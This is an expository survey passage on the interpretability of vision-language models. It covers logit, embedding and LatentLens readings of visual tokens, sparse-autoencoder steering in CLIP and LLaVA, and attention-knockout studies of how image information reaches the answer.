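A lens describes an internal vector by the words whose vectors it most resembles. Krojer and colleagues put the common lenses into one scheme. Each has a set of reference vectors $r_j$, each with a description $d_j$, and a similarity function $f$. For the visual token at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, the lens computes

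$$s_j = f\big(h_i^{(\ell)},\, r_j\big)$$

and returns the descriptions with the highest scores.

The embedding lens compares a visual token's vector with the backbone's input vectors for single vocabulary entries, using cosine similarity. The logit lens takes dot products with the output matrix, which normally turns the final vector into scores for the next word. Krojer and colleagues introduced LatentLens, which uses vectors for words in context. They ran almost 3 million short descriptions of image regions through the backbone and stored vectors from eight layers. A language model reads from left to right, so the stored vector for a word can reflect the words before it.

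Suppose that the visual token for a patch on the cat's ear is $(3, 4)$, which has length 5. The three lenses might then give these scores:

| Lens | Candidate | Reference vector | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding lens | "ear" | (0, 1) | 0.80 |
| | "cat" | (1, 0) | 0.60 |
| Logit lens | "ear" | (0, 1) | 4 |
| | "ring" | (2, 1) | 10 |
| LatentLens | "ear" in "a grey cat's ear" | (1, 2) | 0.98 |
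| | "ear" in "a ripe corn ear" | (−1, 2) | 0.45 |

The embedding lens returns "ear". The logit lens returns "ring" because it predicts the next piece of text, and "ear" is often followed by "ring", as in "earring". Krojer and colleagues found the same pattern in an image of printed text, where LatentLens returned "couch" for one patch and the logit lens returned "potato". LatentLens can also distinguish a cat's ear from an ear of corn.

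Real readings are messier. For one randomly chosen patch, after layer 16 of a model combining OLMo with CLIP, the embedding lens returned "him", "men" and "Boys". The logit lens returned "minority", "mostly" and "oya". LatentLens returned phrases including "older man sitting on wooden bench".

### How many visual tokens are readable?

Krojer and colleagues paired each of three language models (OLMo, Qwen2 and Llama 3) with each of three encoders (CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2), training only the connector in each pair. They also studied six published models, including LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL. For 100 patches at each tested layer, they gave GPT-5 the image with a box around the patch and its neighbours, along with the top five words from one lens. A token counted as interpretable if at least one word named something in the box, related more abstractly to the box's contents, or named something elsewhere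 in the image.

Averaged over all 15 models and their layers, 68% of visual tokens were interpretable with LatentLens, 32% with the embedding lens and 24% with the logit lens. In the nine controlled pairs, the share with LatentLens was mostly 60 to 85% at every layer, including the input. With the embedding lens, it was 34 to 62% at the input for models with OLMo but less than 20% for those with Qwen2. With the logit lens, it stayed below 25% in the early layers and reached 60 to 80% in the late layers of the OLMo models. The LatentLens average varied widely among the published models, from 86% for Molmo-7B-D to only 33 to 35% for the larger Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B.

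The comparison favours LatentLens in two ways. Its reference vectors come from descriptions of pictures, while the other lenses search a whole vocabulary that includes fragments of computer code. The judge also saw complete words from LatentLens but often only pieces of words from the others. Restricting the embedding lens to whole words that occur in the same descriptions would show how much of the gap comes from using context.

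### A nearest word always exists

Every visual token has a nearest neighbour in the model's vocabulary, even if the token carries no information about the image. In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) grouped the visual tokens that enter the backbone and found that about 40% were almost the same whatever the image showed. One such group was closest to the word fragment "igh" and another to "jav". Removing these tokens did not reduce performance. In LLaVA-1.5, for example, removing two of the groups changed the average score on a set of benchmarks from 52.7 to 52.8.

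The first group is the unusually long patch vectors that *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2024) linked to information about the whole image. Fan and colleagues dispute this link because the group's average vectors for different images had a cosine similarity above 0.99. A cosine of 0.99 still allows an angle of about 8 degrees, so the vectors could carry some image-specific information. The removal test is better evidence that LLaVA doesn't need that information for these benchmarks.

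A baseline can show how often a judge would call meaningless neighbours interpretable. Krojer and colleagues tested a connector saved after only 100 of its 12,000 training steps, when it had learned very little. With the same reference phrases and the same judge, about 12% of its visual tokens were interpretable, compared with 71% after full training. The large pool of phrases doesn't produce high scores by itself. Using 1% of the pool lowered the average across three models only from 72% to 67%.

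Another of their controls gives a higher baseline for the share of tokens that count as interpretable. When they trained a connector only to answer whether an object was at the top or bottom of an image, the share fell from 72% to about 38%, and the words that still counted were a few generic ones such as "upper", "background" and "outside". "Upper" may reflect something the connector had learned, since its task was about position, but "background" fits part of almost any photograph. Some of the 68% could come from generic words like these.

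A shuffled test would measure this directly by giving the judge an image with words retrieved for a different image. Krojer and colleagues don't report such a test for individual patches. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) uses a similar control for whole images, subtracting the average similarity of mismatched images and captions at each layer. It reports that matching pairs are still closer than chance.

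The judge is also a model, and may find connections that people would not. Krojer and colleagues labelled 1,020 cases themselves and agreed with GPT-5 on 84.4% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.68:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.844 - 0.51}{1 - 0.51} \approx 0.68$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. This level of agreement is good enough to support the large differences between lenses, but the labellers had also designed the method. They used the same broad criteria as the judge, so their agreement with it doesn't show whether those criteria are too generous.

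### Where LLaVA keeps information about an object

Removing visual tokens provides evidence that doesn't depend on a judge's interpretation of words. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, tested whether LLaVA-1.5 keeps information about an object at the positions where the object appears. They used photographs with one small object of a given kind that LLaVA recognised in the original image but not when noise covered the object. They replaced selected visual tokens with an average token and counted how many correct answers became wrong.

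| Tokens replaced | Average number | Object missing from description | Wrong answer to "Is there a …?" | Wrong answer to open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The object's own | 12.6 | 33% | 15% | 33% |
| The object's and adjacent ones | 33.4 | 72% | 51% | 87% |
| Those with the highest gradient scores | 40 | 49% | 36% | 50% |
| Random | 40 | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Unusually long ones | 3.1 | 5% | 0% | 3% |

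The gradient scores estimate how much each token affects the answer "Yes", so they are a much stronger baseline than choosing tokens at random. Replacing the object and its surroundings still did more damage with fewer tokens. Information about small objects therefore stays close to where they appear in the image, although the neighbouring tokens also hold a good deal of it. Because of how Neo and colleagues selected the photographs, the result applies to objects that LLaVA can't guess from the rest of the scene.

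Neo and colleagues then applied the logit lens to 170 photographs with larger objects and measured the share of each object's positions where the top word was exactly its class name, such as "dog". This share averaged 23.7% in the best layer for each photograph, which was on average about layer 26 of 33. For a small version of Qwen2-VL, the figure was only 6.5%, again in a late layer. This strict criterion misses good readings. On a patterned sweater, for example, the lens returned "diam" and "cross", which they took to describe the pattern.

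In these results, readable words appear in the later layers, but the logit lens is poorly suited to finding them earlier because it compares every layer with vectors that the model uses only at its output. Krojer and colleagues also tried the Tuned Lens, which applies a learned correction to each layer before the output matrix. It gave little or no improvement on visual tokens, so a simple correction doesn't remove the problem.

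### When visual tokens begin to use text features

A language model's SAEs can be used to examine its middle layers without the output matrix. In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) used a linear layer to connect a frozen CLIP encoder to a frozen Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters. Because the language model was unchanged, they could use published SAEs that other researchers had trained on its text activations. Each layer has its own SAE, whose entries represent the features that text produces in that layer.

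They applied these SAEs to the visual tokens and measured three things at each layer:

1. The reconstruction error, which is low if text features can account for the visual token.
2. The share of SAE entries that are active. If the visual token uses text features in the normal way, this share should be close to the share for text.
3. Whether the descriptions of the strongest entries match the image. After removing very common entries, the researchers took the three strongest for each image and asked GPT-4o whether any of their descriptions matched something in it.

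For comparison, Venhoff and colleagues gave the language model the same information in words. All three measures converged around layer 18 of 26, which they interpret as the point where visual tokens become language features. They conclude that the encoder's output is poorly matched to the language model's early layers.

Vector length could explain part of the early mismatch. Krojer and colleagues found that visual tokens were longer than text tokens in all nine of their controlled pairs, often by a factor of 10 to 100. For example, if SAE entries activate above a threshold of 1, a text vector that produces values of 3 and 0.5 on two entries activates only the first. A visual token in the same direction but ten times as long produces 30 and 5, which activates both. The SAE's code is then less sparse, and its error is probably larger. If Gemma 2's visual tokens are also unusually long in the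 early layers, the first two measures would show a mismatch there even if the directions agreed. The match between descriptions and images is less affected because it depends on which entries are strongest.

### Early or late alignment

Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, dispute the claim that alignment appears only in later layers. They worked in the opposite direction, from text to image. For a word such as "Jupiter", they took its vector at one layer of Gemma 3 and subtracted the average vector of 100 other words. They then adjusted the pixels of a grey image until its visual tokens, minus those of a plain grey image, pointed in the same direction. If GPT-5, which played no part in the search, could recognise Jupiter in the result, the word's vector must have contained information about what Jupiter looks like.

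At layer 1, GPT-5 recognised more than 50% of the animals, 50% of the activities and 70% of the seasons. It received a hint about the category, so guessing alone would have given the right season about a quarter of the time. Without hints, it reliably recognised only animals. The results got worse in the middle layers, where other methods find good alignment. Wybitul and colleagues point out that a failed search doesn't show that alignment is absent, so their figures are a lower bound.

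| Method | What it compares a visual token with | Where it finds alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding lens | Single words at the input | From the input in some models |
| LatentLens | Words in context, from any of eight layers | From the input in most models |
| Logit lens | Words the model could output next | Mainly in later layers |
| Text SAEs | Features of text at the same layer | Around layer 18 of 26 |
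| Image synthesis | What distinguishes a word from other words at the same layer | From layer 1 for some concepts |

Much of the disagreement comes from these different comparisons. Krojer and colleagues found that visual tokens in early layers most resembled text representations from the middle layers of the backbone. In OLMo with SigLIP, most of the input visual tokens' nearest neighbours came from layer 8. In Qwen2 with SigLIP, most neighbours came from layer 16, whatever the layer of the visual token. They call this the Mid-Layer Leap and also found it in all six published models. A visual token can therefore be readable at the input and still be a poor match for an SAE trained on text from layer 1.

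The encoder has already processed the image through many layers, which may be why its output resembles text that the backbone has partly processed. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) found a similar pattern in vision and language models trained separately, where later vision layers matched higher language layers best. In the controlled pairs, visual tokens also changed little in the backbone. Their cosine similarity to their input vectors often stayed above 0.8 up to the middle layers, while for text tokens it often fell below 0.4 by layer 4. The text representations thus move towards the visual ones more than the visual ones move towards them, at least when the backbone is frozen. In Qwen2-VL, whose backbone changed during training, the visual tokens changed much more.

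Fan and colleagues also tested behaviour. They report that inserting visual tokens directly into the middle layers is sufficient, and that the earliest layers do little useful processing of them and can even reduce performance. Back-patching, which copies visual tokens from later layers into earlier ones, tests a related idea.

The leap doesn't fully explain the late SAE result. Layer 18 of 26 is more than two-thirds of the way through Gemma 2, while the best text matches for early visual tokens in OLMo came from about a quarter of the way through. The two results come from different models and also use different standards. LatentLens requires only one good word among five, while a low reconstruction error requires text features to account for nearly the whole vector. One could test whether the results agree by applying the SAE from a middle layer to early visual tokens rescaled to the length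 of text vectors.

Image synthesis does compare vectors at the same layer, but it first subtracts the average image vector from the image vectors and the average text vector from the text vectors. This removes any constant offset between images and text, like the modality gap in CLIP. The directions that distinguish "cat" from other concepts can therefore be similar at layer 1 even if the full vectors are far apart. Venhoff and colleagues reconstructed the full vectors, so an offset could raise their error without affecting the synthesised images.

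### Readable tokens and used tokens

None of the lenses shows that the backbone uses the words they return. In a photograph of apples, for example, Neo and colleagues found that the logit lens returned numbers at some background positions, possibly a count of the apples. Replacing the tokens at those positions didn't change LLaVA's description, and the numbers still appeared in the logit lens afterwards, so they seem to have been a by-product of the backbone's processing.

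Krojer and colleagues say they don't know whether what they read in the visual tokens affects the output. They began an experiment that set either the interpretable or the uninterpretable tokens to zero and compared the captions, but some backbones behaved strangely and they considered the results too preliminary to publish. In their models with DINOv2, the visual tokens were about as readable as those from CLIP and SigLIP, but the captions averaged 4.4 out of 10, compared with 6.8. A word can be related to a patch without carrying the detail that a good caption needs, much as BEIT gave GPT-J the right kind of animal but often the wrong species.

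Removing object tokens from LLaVA shows that the model uses them, but not which of the information they contain it uses. A more specific test would change only the part of a visual token that a lens decodes as "cat", moving it towards "dog", and check whether the caption changes to match. Other researchers have edited visual tokens based on logit-lens readings to reduce hallucinations.

A backbone can also use visual tokens without first making them more word-like. Fan and colleagues skipped the backbone's MLPs for visual tokens and the attention among those tokens, but still let text tokens attend to them. This made little difference on most standard tasks, and only a small group of tasks that depend heavily on vision did better when the steps were kept. For the other tasks, the connector's output was already usable, so the late rise in the logit lens may reflect processing that isn't needed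 for the answer.

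## Sparse features in generative models and what steering them shows

A lens shows what a visual token resembles, but testing whether the model responds to that content requires changing the token. In steering, researchers make this change through an SAE by setting one entry's activation to a new value while the model runs, then compare the output with the original. In a generative vision-language model, they can attach the SAE to the image encoder or the language backbone, and they can train a backbone SAE on text alone or on images and text. These choices determine which features they can find.

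| SAE | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| On the image encoder | Visual properties, including ones that have no name | How the backbone interprets them, and any effect of the question |
| On the backbone, trained on text | Features that visual tokens share with text, often with labels that already exist | Visual properties that never occur in text activations |
| On the backbone, trained on images and text | Both shared features and features specific to images | Whether the encoder supplied a feature or the backbone computed it |

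For the photograph of the grey cat, an encoder SAE might have a feature for the exact texture of the fur. A text-trained SAE could have one for cats in general, but probably not one for that texture.

### Steering CLIP on its own

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 49,152 entries on the residual stream of a small CLIP model, ViT-B/32. To test an entry, they set its activation to a fixed strength at every patch and recorded how CLIP's scores for 5,000 words changed. A softmax turns the scores for image $i$ into a probability for each word $v$, written $P_i(v)$ before steering and $\tilde{P}_i(v)$ after it. The steerability of entry $f$ over a set of images $\mathcal{I}$ is then

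$$S_f = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{I}|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{I}}\sum_{v}\big(\tilde{P}_i(v) - P_i(v)\big)^2$$

The score is close to 1 if steering moves nearly all the probability to one word that had almost none before, and about $10 \times 0.1^2 = 0.1$ if it spreads the probability evenly over ten words. The threshold for calling an entry steerable was 0.1. At a strength of 150, above which nothing further changed, 1,322 of the 12,000 entries tested in the last layer (11%) passed. About 100 of them moved all the probability to a single word, such as "dragon".

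The score measures how concentrated the effect is, not whether the promoted words are related in meaning. An entry that promoted "carrot" and "organization" equally would score 0.5, while one that promoted "aircraft", "aviation" and "rescue" equally would score 0.33. Joseph and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also report that SAE entries gave access to about 550 of the 5,000 words, compared with about 50 for the model's own coordinates. But they sampled a quarter of each, about 12,000 entries and only 192 coordinates. The share of steerable units was similar for both, so the SAE's advantage comes from its size.

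In other experiments, the researchers removed features instead of amplifying them. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, blond hair can mislead CLIP when it classifies people as male or female. In Waterbirds, the background can mislead it when it classifies the bird. For each layer, the researchers selected the entries that were more active on average when the misleading cue was present, and set them to zero. They chose the selection threshold on separate validation images. The strict version of this choice required the best accuracy both overall and for the worst group, while the relaxed version allowed a loss of up to 4% in the other groups. The table gives the result for the best layer and SAE.

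| Worst-group accuracy | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 77.8% | 22.4% |
| SAE entries removed, strict | 81.1% | 24.6% |
| SAE entries removed, relaxed | 86.7% | 36.6% |
| Raw coordinates removed, relaxed | 80.6% | 22.4% |
| Random SAE entries removed, relaxed | 78.9% | 22.6% |

The gains under the strict version are small. All the worst-group figures for CelebA are multiples of 1/180, so that group probably contained 180 photographs, and the increase from 77.8% to 81.1% is six photographs. The relaxed gains are more convincing, especially since raw coordinates did much worse. The random entries are a weak control, because most entries are inactive on most images and removing them changes nothing. Entries that were equally active but unrelated to the cue would be a better control. On Waterbirds, Gandelsman and colleagues gained more by removing attention heads, although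 they used other CLIP models.

Removing features also made CLIP less vulnerable to misleading words written on an image, like the "iPod" label on the apple. Joseph and colleagues found 495 entries in the last layer that responded to such writing or pointed in similar directions. Setting them to zero raised accuracy on three sets of altered images from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67%, and from 54% to 79%, and lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 points. The best earlier defence, which adds a learned token to the class names, reached 73%, 66% and 83% on the same three sets. Combining the two gave 73%, 67% and 88%, so they seem to correct partly different errors.

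### Inserting a pencil into LLaVA's input

CLIP's output is a set of scores. When the same kind of encoder is part of LLaVA, a change to one of its features can affect a whole sentence. Pach and colleagues trained a Matryoshka SAE on patch vectors from layer 22 of CLIP's ViT-L/14 and inserted it between the encoder and the connector of LLaVA-1.5. Their procedure has four steps:

1. The encoder turns the image into 576 patch vectors.
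2. The SAE turns each patch vector into a code.
3. The researchers set one entry, $k$, to the same value $\alpha$ in all 576 codes.
4. The SAE's decoder turns the codes back into patch vectors, which continue through the connector to the backbone.

If $\hat{v}_i$ is the SAE's ordinary reconstruction of patch $i$, $a_i^k$ the entry's ordinary activation there and $d_k$ its direction, the backbone receives a vector based on

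$$\hat{v}_i + (\alpha - a_i^k)\,d_k$$

This steering method adds the "pencil" direction to every part of the image, whereas a pencil in a photograph might cover only a few patches. In one example, the researchers gave LLaVA a plain white image and asked for a short love poem. Without steering, the poem mentioned the colour white. As they increased the value of a sparse feature for pencils, the poem first took on attributes of pencils and then was only about pencils.

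Negative values had the opposite effect. LLaVA correctly described a photograph of a cutting board with knives and strawberries. As the value of a knife entry fell, LLaVA first called the knives wooden utensils and then left them out, but it still mentioned the board and the strawberries. In another photograph, it first called a laptop a computer monitor and then left it out.

To measure the effect over many entries, Pach and colleagues asked LLaVA to name what the image showed in one word, with $\alpha$ set to 100. They used CLIP to compare this word with the 16 images that activated the entry most. Steering raised the average similarity from 0.212 to 0.259 with a white image and 1,000 entries, and from 0.211 to 0.263 with 1,000 ImageNet photographs and ten entries. For comparison, ImageNet images had an average similarity of 0.283 with their own class name and 0.185 with a random one. Both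 increases were about half the difference between these two scores.

The researchers took the first 1,000 entries and the first ten, not a random sample. The SAE had 65,536 entries, so all of these belong to the first nested group, and the averages may not hold for the more specific entries that come later.

### Backbone features from images and text

An SAE trained on the image encoder can't show what happens to a feature among the language backbone's word tokens. In *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained a TopK SAE on layer 25 of LLaVA-NeXT-8B, using the images and text from the model's fine-tuning. The SAE had 131,072 features, with 256 active at each token. For each of 5,000 features, they had a larger version of LLaVA describe what the most active regions of the top five images had in common.

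The researchers tested these descriptions by having other models outline the described object in the image. On average, the outline and the active region overlapped with a score of 0.20, where 1 is a perfect match and random images scored 0.005. People judged 75% of the descriptions they checked to be consistent with the active regions. Many of the strongest entries represented colours, shapes and patterns, which text-trained SAEs rarely have. In a joyful picture, the "happy" entry ranked only 78th.

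Zhang and colleagues steered these entries by setting them to a high value, such as 50, at every token. An entry active on pictures of eating and on the printed word "hungry" turned a story about Alice and Bob into one about greed. An entry for chairs produced a story about a chairman. This suggests that the backbone may treat a visual feature partly as a word with several meanings, which an encoder SAE could not have revealed.

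Striking examples like these were rare. The researchers showed the model a white image, asked what it saw and steered 100 object entries one at a time. Only 11 changed the answer. GPT-4o rated the relevance of the steered output at 6.36 out of 10 for selected cases and 2.02 for a random selection. The low success rate may mean that most entries have little effect on their own, or that a late change to a blank image does not affect the model's answer.

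In another experiment, the model wrongly claimed that a map showed Bolivia. Zhang and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much zeroing each entry at each token would change the model's preference for "yes" over "no". The word "Bolivia" in the question contributed most to the wrong answer. Hoping to shift the model towards text in the image, they then amplified an entry for the word "Barcelona" on street signs, and the model stopped making the claim. Amplifying an entry for "Los" on traffic signs had a similar effect. But in a test on 100 questions, amplifying an entry unrelated to the question improved nine answers and worsened two. Amplifying a feature can evidently change an answer even when the feature represents nothing the answer depends on, perhaps because the disturbance makes the model less sure of its first response.

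Other studies examine how many features image and text tokens share. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on images and text in LLaVA-NeXT and found that the two had largely separate features, though they shared more in deeper layers. They also changed the model's output by editing the directions that represent ImageNet classes. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) compared the most active 1% of SAE entries for pictures and for text about the same class in LLaVA-1.5. For most classes, some entries overlapped, but the paper calls this analysis preliminary and qualitative.

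### Text-trained features on visual tokens

Training a new SAE for every model takes a lot of compute, and someone then has to label its features. Text-trained features would save most of that work if they also described visual tokens. The best-known evidence that they can comes from Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024). Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained SAEs on text activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet and found that some features also responded to images. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, was active on photographs of the bridge. The model must therefore represent some concepts similarly in text and images. The examples don't show what share of an image's representation such features cover.

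A note Anthropic published in October 2025 also concerns visual features, but in drawings made of ASCII characters or written as SVG code, a text format for graphics. The model receives these drawings as text, so the results don't show how it processes pixels.

Chen, Gallifant and colleagues tested the transfer in an open model and shared the results as work in progress. They applied SAEs trained on the Gemma 2B language model to a version of LLaVA built on it, using small photographs from 100 classes. In the first layer, the most common feature for dolphins was labelled as information about cooking recipes and server deployment. By layer 10, a feature for underwater animals and marine research was active for 88 of 100 dolphin pictures. At layer 12, one of the most common features for cloud pictures was about cloud computing. As with the chair that became a chairman, the visual token seems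 to have activated a feature associated with the word.

They also trained a simple classifier on these entries. It came close to LLaVA's own image encoder, which had an F1 score of 0.85. F1 penalises both missed and mistaken labels. A classifier that used only the token marking the end of the image reached 0.48. This suggests that the text-trained entries preserve information about the class, but the comparison doesn't show that their meanings matter, because a classifier that can combine thousands of entries may do well even if their labels are wrong. A classifier trained on the raw visual tokens would be a fairer baseline.

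*SAE-V* (2025) compared text-trained SAEs with SAEs trained on both images and text. The SAEs trained on both reconstructed activations better in every model tested. In LLaVA-NeXT-7B, however, they also used about twice as many active entries (192.5 against 94.5), which makes reconstruction easier. In Chameleon-7B, the text-trained SAE activated abnormally many entries, probably because it had not been trained on visual tokens. Whether text-trained features transfer therefore depends on the model.

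This limits what researchers can do with the largest public collections of SAEs. Prisma, an open-source toolkit for vision models, offers more than 80 SAEs for image encoders. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, covers every size of Gemma 3 but was trained only on text activations. A researcher could use Prisma to study features in CLIP and Gemma Scope 2 to study how Gemma 3 processes text. Claude's Golden Gate Bridge feature is a reason to try the text-trained SAEs on Gemma 3's visual tokens too, but researchers would first have to check how accurately the SAEs reconstruct those tokens at each layer.

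### Training visual tokens to fit text features

Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, avoid the mismatch by changing the model. Their method, VISTA, trains the connector so that text-trained SAEs can reconstruct the visual tokens. The encoder, the backbone and the SAEs stay frozen. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{\ell \in M}\big\lVert \mathrm{SAE}_\ell(h^{(\ell)}) - h^{(\ell)}\big\rVert_2^2$$

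where $h^{(\ell)}$ stands for the visual tokens at layer $\ell$ and $M$ is the set of layers where the penalty applies, usually the first five. The first term rewards correct text, as usual.

Without the penalty, visual tokens fitted the SAEs only in the late layers of Gemma 2, as Venhoff and colleagues had found, and in no layer of Llama 3.1. With the penalty, they fitted from the first layer in both models. For Gemma 2 with DINOv2 as its encoder, the share of images whose strongest SAE entries matched the picture roughly tripled on average. The penalty is low for any vector that the SAE can reconstruct, even if its entries have nothing to do with the image, so training to reduce it does not by itself explain the increase. The smallest model did slightly worse on most benchmarks, while the Llama model improved on most.

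VISTA also shows that a visual token's position can be misleading. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, the token that most strongly activated an object's entry was inside the object's box in 93% of cases with DINOv2, but only 20% with CLIP. This may be because CLIP's training rewards a good summary of the whole image.

Kravets and colleagues steered the model by adding or subtracting a text feature's direction, multiplied by 10, only at the visual tokens inside an object's box. They tested this on 100 COCO photographs. A language model gave each new description 2 points if the object had changed as intended and the rest still fitted the image, 1 point if the object had changed but the description also invented something, and 0 if steering failed. They compared VISTA with Pach and colleagues' encoder SAE and with PatchSAE, an encoder SAE trained on individual patches.

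| Average score, from 0 to 2 | Encoder | Removing an object | Replacing an object |
|---|---|---|---|
| VISTA | DINOv2 | 1.43 | 1.46 |
| Same steering, ordinary connector | DINOv2 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| VISTA | CLIP | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Same steering, ordinary connector | CLIP | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Pach and colleagues' SAE, all patches | CLIP | 1.06 | 0.65 |
| PatchSAE | CLIP | 0.65 | 0.99 |

The paper reports gains of 35% and 47% over the best encoder SAE, but VISTA used DINOv2 in that comparison while the encoder SAEs used CLIP. When VISTA also used CLIP, it did worse than both encoder SAEs and slightly worse than an ordinary connector. The advantage therefore depends at least as much on the choice of encoder as on steering in the backbone.

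Kravets and colleagues treat the failure with an ordinary connector as evidence that the penalty aligned the visual tokens with text features. The failure could also occur because visual tokens are very long vectors, as Krojer and colleagues found. Adding a step of length 10 at right angles to a token of length 10 turns it by 45 degrees, but the same step turns a token of length 100 by less than 6 degrees. The penalty probably makes visual tokens closer in length to text tokens, so the same step would have a larger effect. Scaling the step to each token's length would distinguish between the two explanations.

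For VISTA, the researchers trained the connector to produce visual tokens that fit text features, so its success also doesn't show that an ordinary LLaVA represents images with those features. Their results for Llama 3.1 suggest that ordinary training may not produce such tokens.

### From a steered output to a feature in use

Successful steering is evidence that the later layers respond to a direction in a certain way. It is weaker evidence that the model uses the direction to process ordinary images, partly because the intervention can be much larger than the feature's ordinary activation. Suppose a model's score for "pencil" depends on the activation vector through a unit readout direction $r$. Adding $\alpha d$ to that vector, where $d$ is the feature's direction, changes the score by $\alpha\,(r \cdot d)$. If $r \cdot d$ is 0.03 and the feature's ordinary activation is 2, the feature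 normally raises the score by 0.06, which has almost no effect. Steering with $\alpha = 100$ raises the score by 3 and multiplies the odds of "pencil" by about 20.

A cosine of 0.03 is also typical for two random directions in a space of 1,024 dimensions, the width of LLaVA's encoder, so adding a random direction at a strength of 100 could noticeably change the scores of many words. Joseph and colleagues' steerability score is particularly vulnerable to this problem because a very large addition pushes every image towards nearly the same vector, and that vector always has a nearest word. They tested random entries when they removed features, but not random directions when they amplified them, so it is unclear how far the 11% exceeds what random directions would achieve.

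Pach and colleagues' similarity test checks whether the new word fits the images that activate the entry, and a random direction would not be expected to favour the right word. Their results are therefore good evidence that LLaVA's backbone processes the pencil direction as related to pencils. But the test compares steered output only with unsteered output, so it can't show how much of the increase another direction from the same SAE would have produced.

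The interventions also create activations that no photograph would produce. An SAE entry is never negative in an ordinary run, so the negative values that made the knives disappear lie outside its normal range. These values also subtract the knife direction from patches that show strawberries. In VISTA, removing an object from its own patches left vectors that the model sometimes described as something else. After the researchers removed a cat from a couch, the model's description included a person in a white shirt. Of 100 removals with DINOv2, 49 succeeded but led to invented details like this.

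A missing word is especially weak evidence, because damaging the object's patches could also remove the word, as happened in Neo and colleagues' tests. Replacing a cat with a dog is a more demanding test because a particular new word has to appear. Failed steering is also ambiguous, since the 89 object entries that had no effect in Zhang and colleagues' test might matter in a real photograph, where other features are active too.

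A more direct test would start with a photograph of a pencil that the model describes correctly. Researchers would set the pencil entry to zero only at the patches where it is active, and check whether the model becomes less likely to write "pencil". They would repeat this with other entries that are equally active at the same patches, and with random directions of the same length. Joseph and colleagues' removal experiments come closest to this test for CLIP, because the entries are often zero. For LLaVA, Zhang and colleagues' gradient estimates also start from ordinary activations, but they are approximations, and the detailed analysis covers only one wrong answer about a map.

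## How visual information travels to the answer

Steering and ablation change what a visual token contains. To learn how that content reaches the answer, researchers can instead block attention between tokens. Only attention moves information between positions, so blocking the right connections should keep the content from reaching the answer.

When LLaVA receives a photograph of a brown dog and the question "What colour is the dog?", the visual tokens come first, then the question tokens, then the final position, where the model produces "brown". Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so information about the colour has two main routes to the final position. On the direct route, the final position attends to the visual tokens for the dog. On the text-mediated route, a question token such as "dog" attends to those visual tokens, and the final position then attends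 to that question token.

### Attention knockout

Attention knockout, which Geva and colleagues introduced for text-only models in 2023, blocks chosen connections by adding a mask to the attention scores before the softmax:

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}} + M + M^{\text{ko}}\right), \qquad M^{\text{ko}}_{pq} = \begin{cases} -\infty & \text{if } p \in \mathcal{T} \text{ and } q \in \mathcal{S} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

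$QK^\top/\sqrt{d}$ is the matrix of ordinary attention scores, and $M$ is the usual mask that blocks attention to later positions. The new mask stops every position in the target set $\mathcal{T}$ from attending to any position in the source set $\mathcal{S}$. Using the image positions as $\mathcal{S}$ and the question positions as $\mathcal{T}$ would cut the first step of the text-mediated route.

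When attention to some tokens is blocked, the softmax raises the remaining weights so that they still sum to one. Suppose a head at the token "dog" gives 0.5 of its attention to the dog's patches, 0.2 to the rest of the image and 0.3 to text. Blocking the whole image raises the share for text from 0.3 to 1. The head loses the image information, but it also writes more than three times as much text information as usual, which could disturb later layers.

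In *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024) blocked nine neighbouring layers at a time, moving this window through the whole backbone, and measured the relative change in the probability of the model's original answer. If blocking the image lowers "brown" from 0.80 to 0.32, the change is −60%. A change of −30% would leave "brown" at 0.56, still the most likely answer, so a large effect doesn't always mean a wrong answer.

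### Stages in LLaVA

Zhang and colleagues tested four LLaVA models on six types of question from GQA, a set of questions about photographs. Some questions offered two options, such as "What was used to make the door, wood or metal?", while others asked about positions, shared attributes or the presence of objects. The researchers used about 920 examples of each type and analysed only those that the model answered correctly. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-13B, whose backbone has 40 layers:

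| Blocked connection | Where the effect appeared | Change in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Question to image | Layers 0 to 4 | About −60% on average |
| Question to image | Around layer 10 | About −21% on average for four question types, less for two |
| Final position to question | Middle layers | Up to about −30% for choices between attributes |
| Final position to image | No clear place | Little, with a slight drop for questions about position |

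They then used GQA's object outlines to separate patches containing the objects in the question from the rest. Blocking the other patches caused most of the early drop, and blocking the object patches caused most of the later one. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a general representation of the image moves into the question tokens first, followed by the details relevant to the question. In the middle layers, the combined information moves from the question tokens to the final position. The logit lens result is consistent with this order, since the answer's probability at the final position rose sharply around the middle of the backbone, first for its lowercase form and later for its capitalized form.

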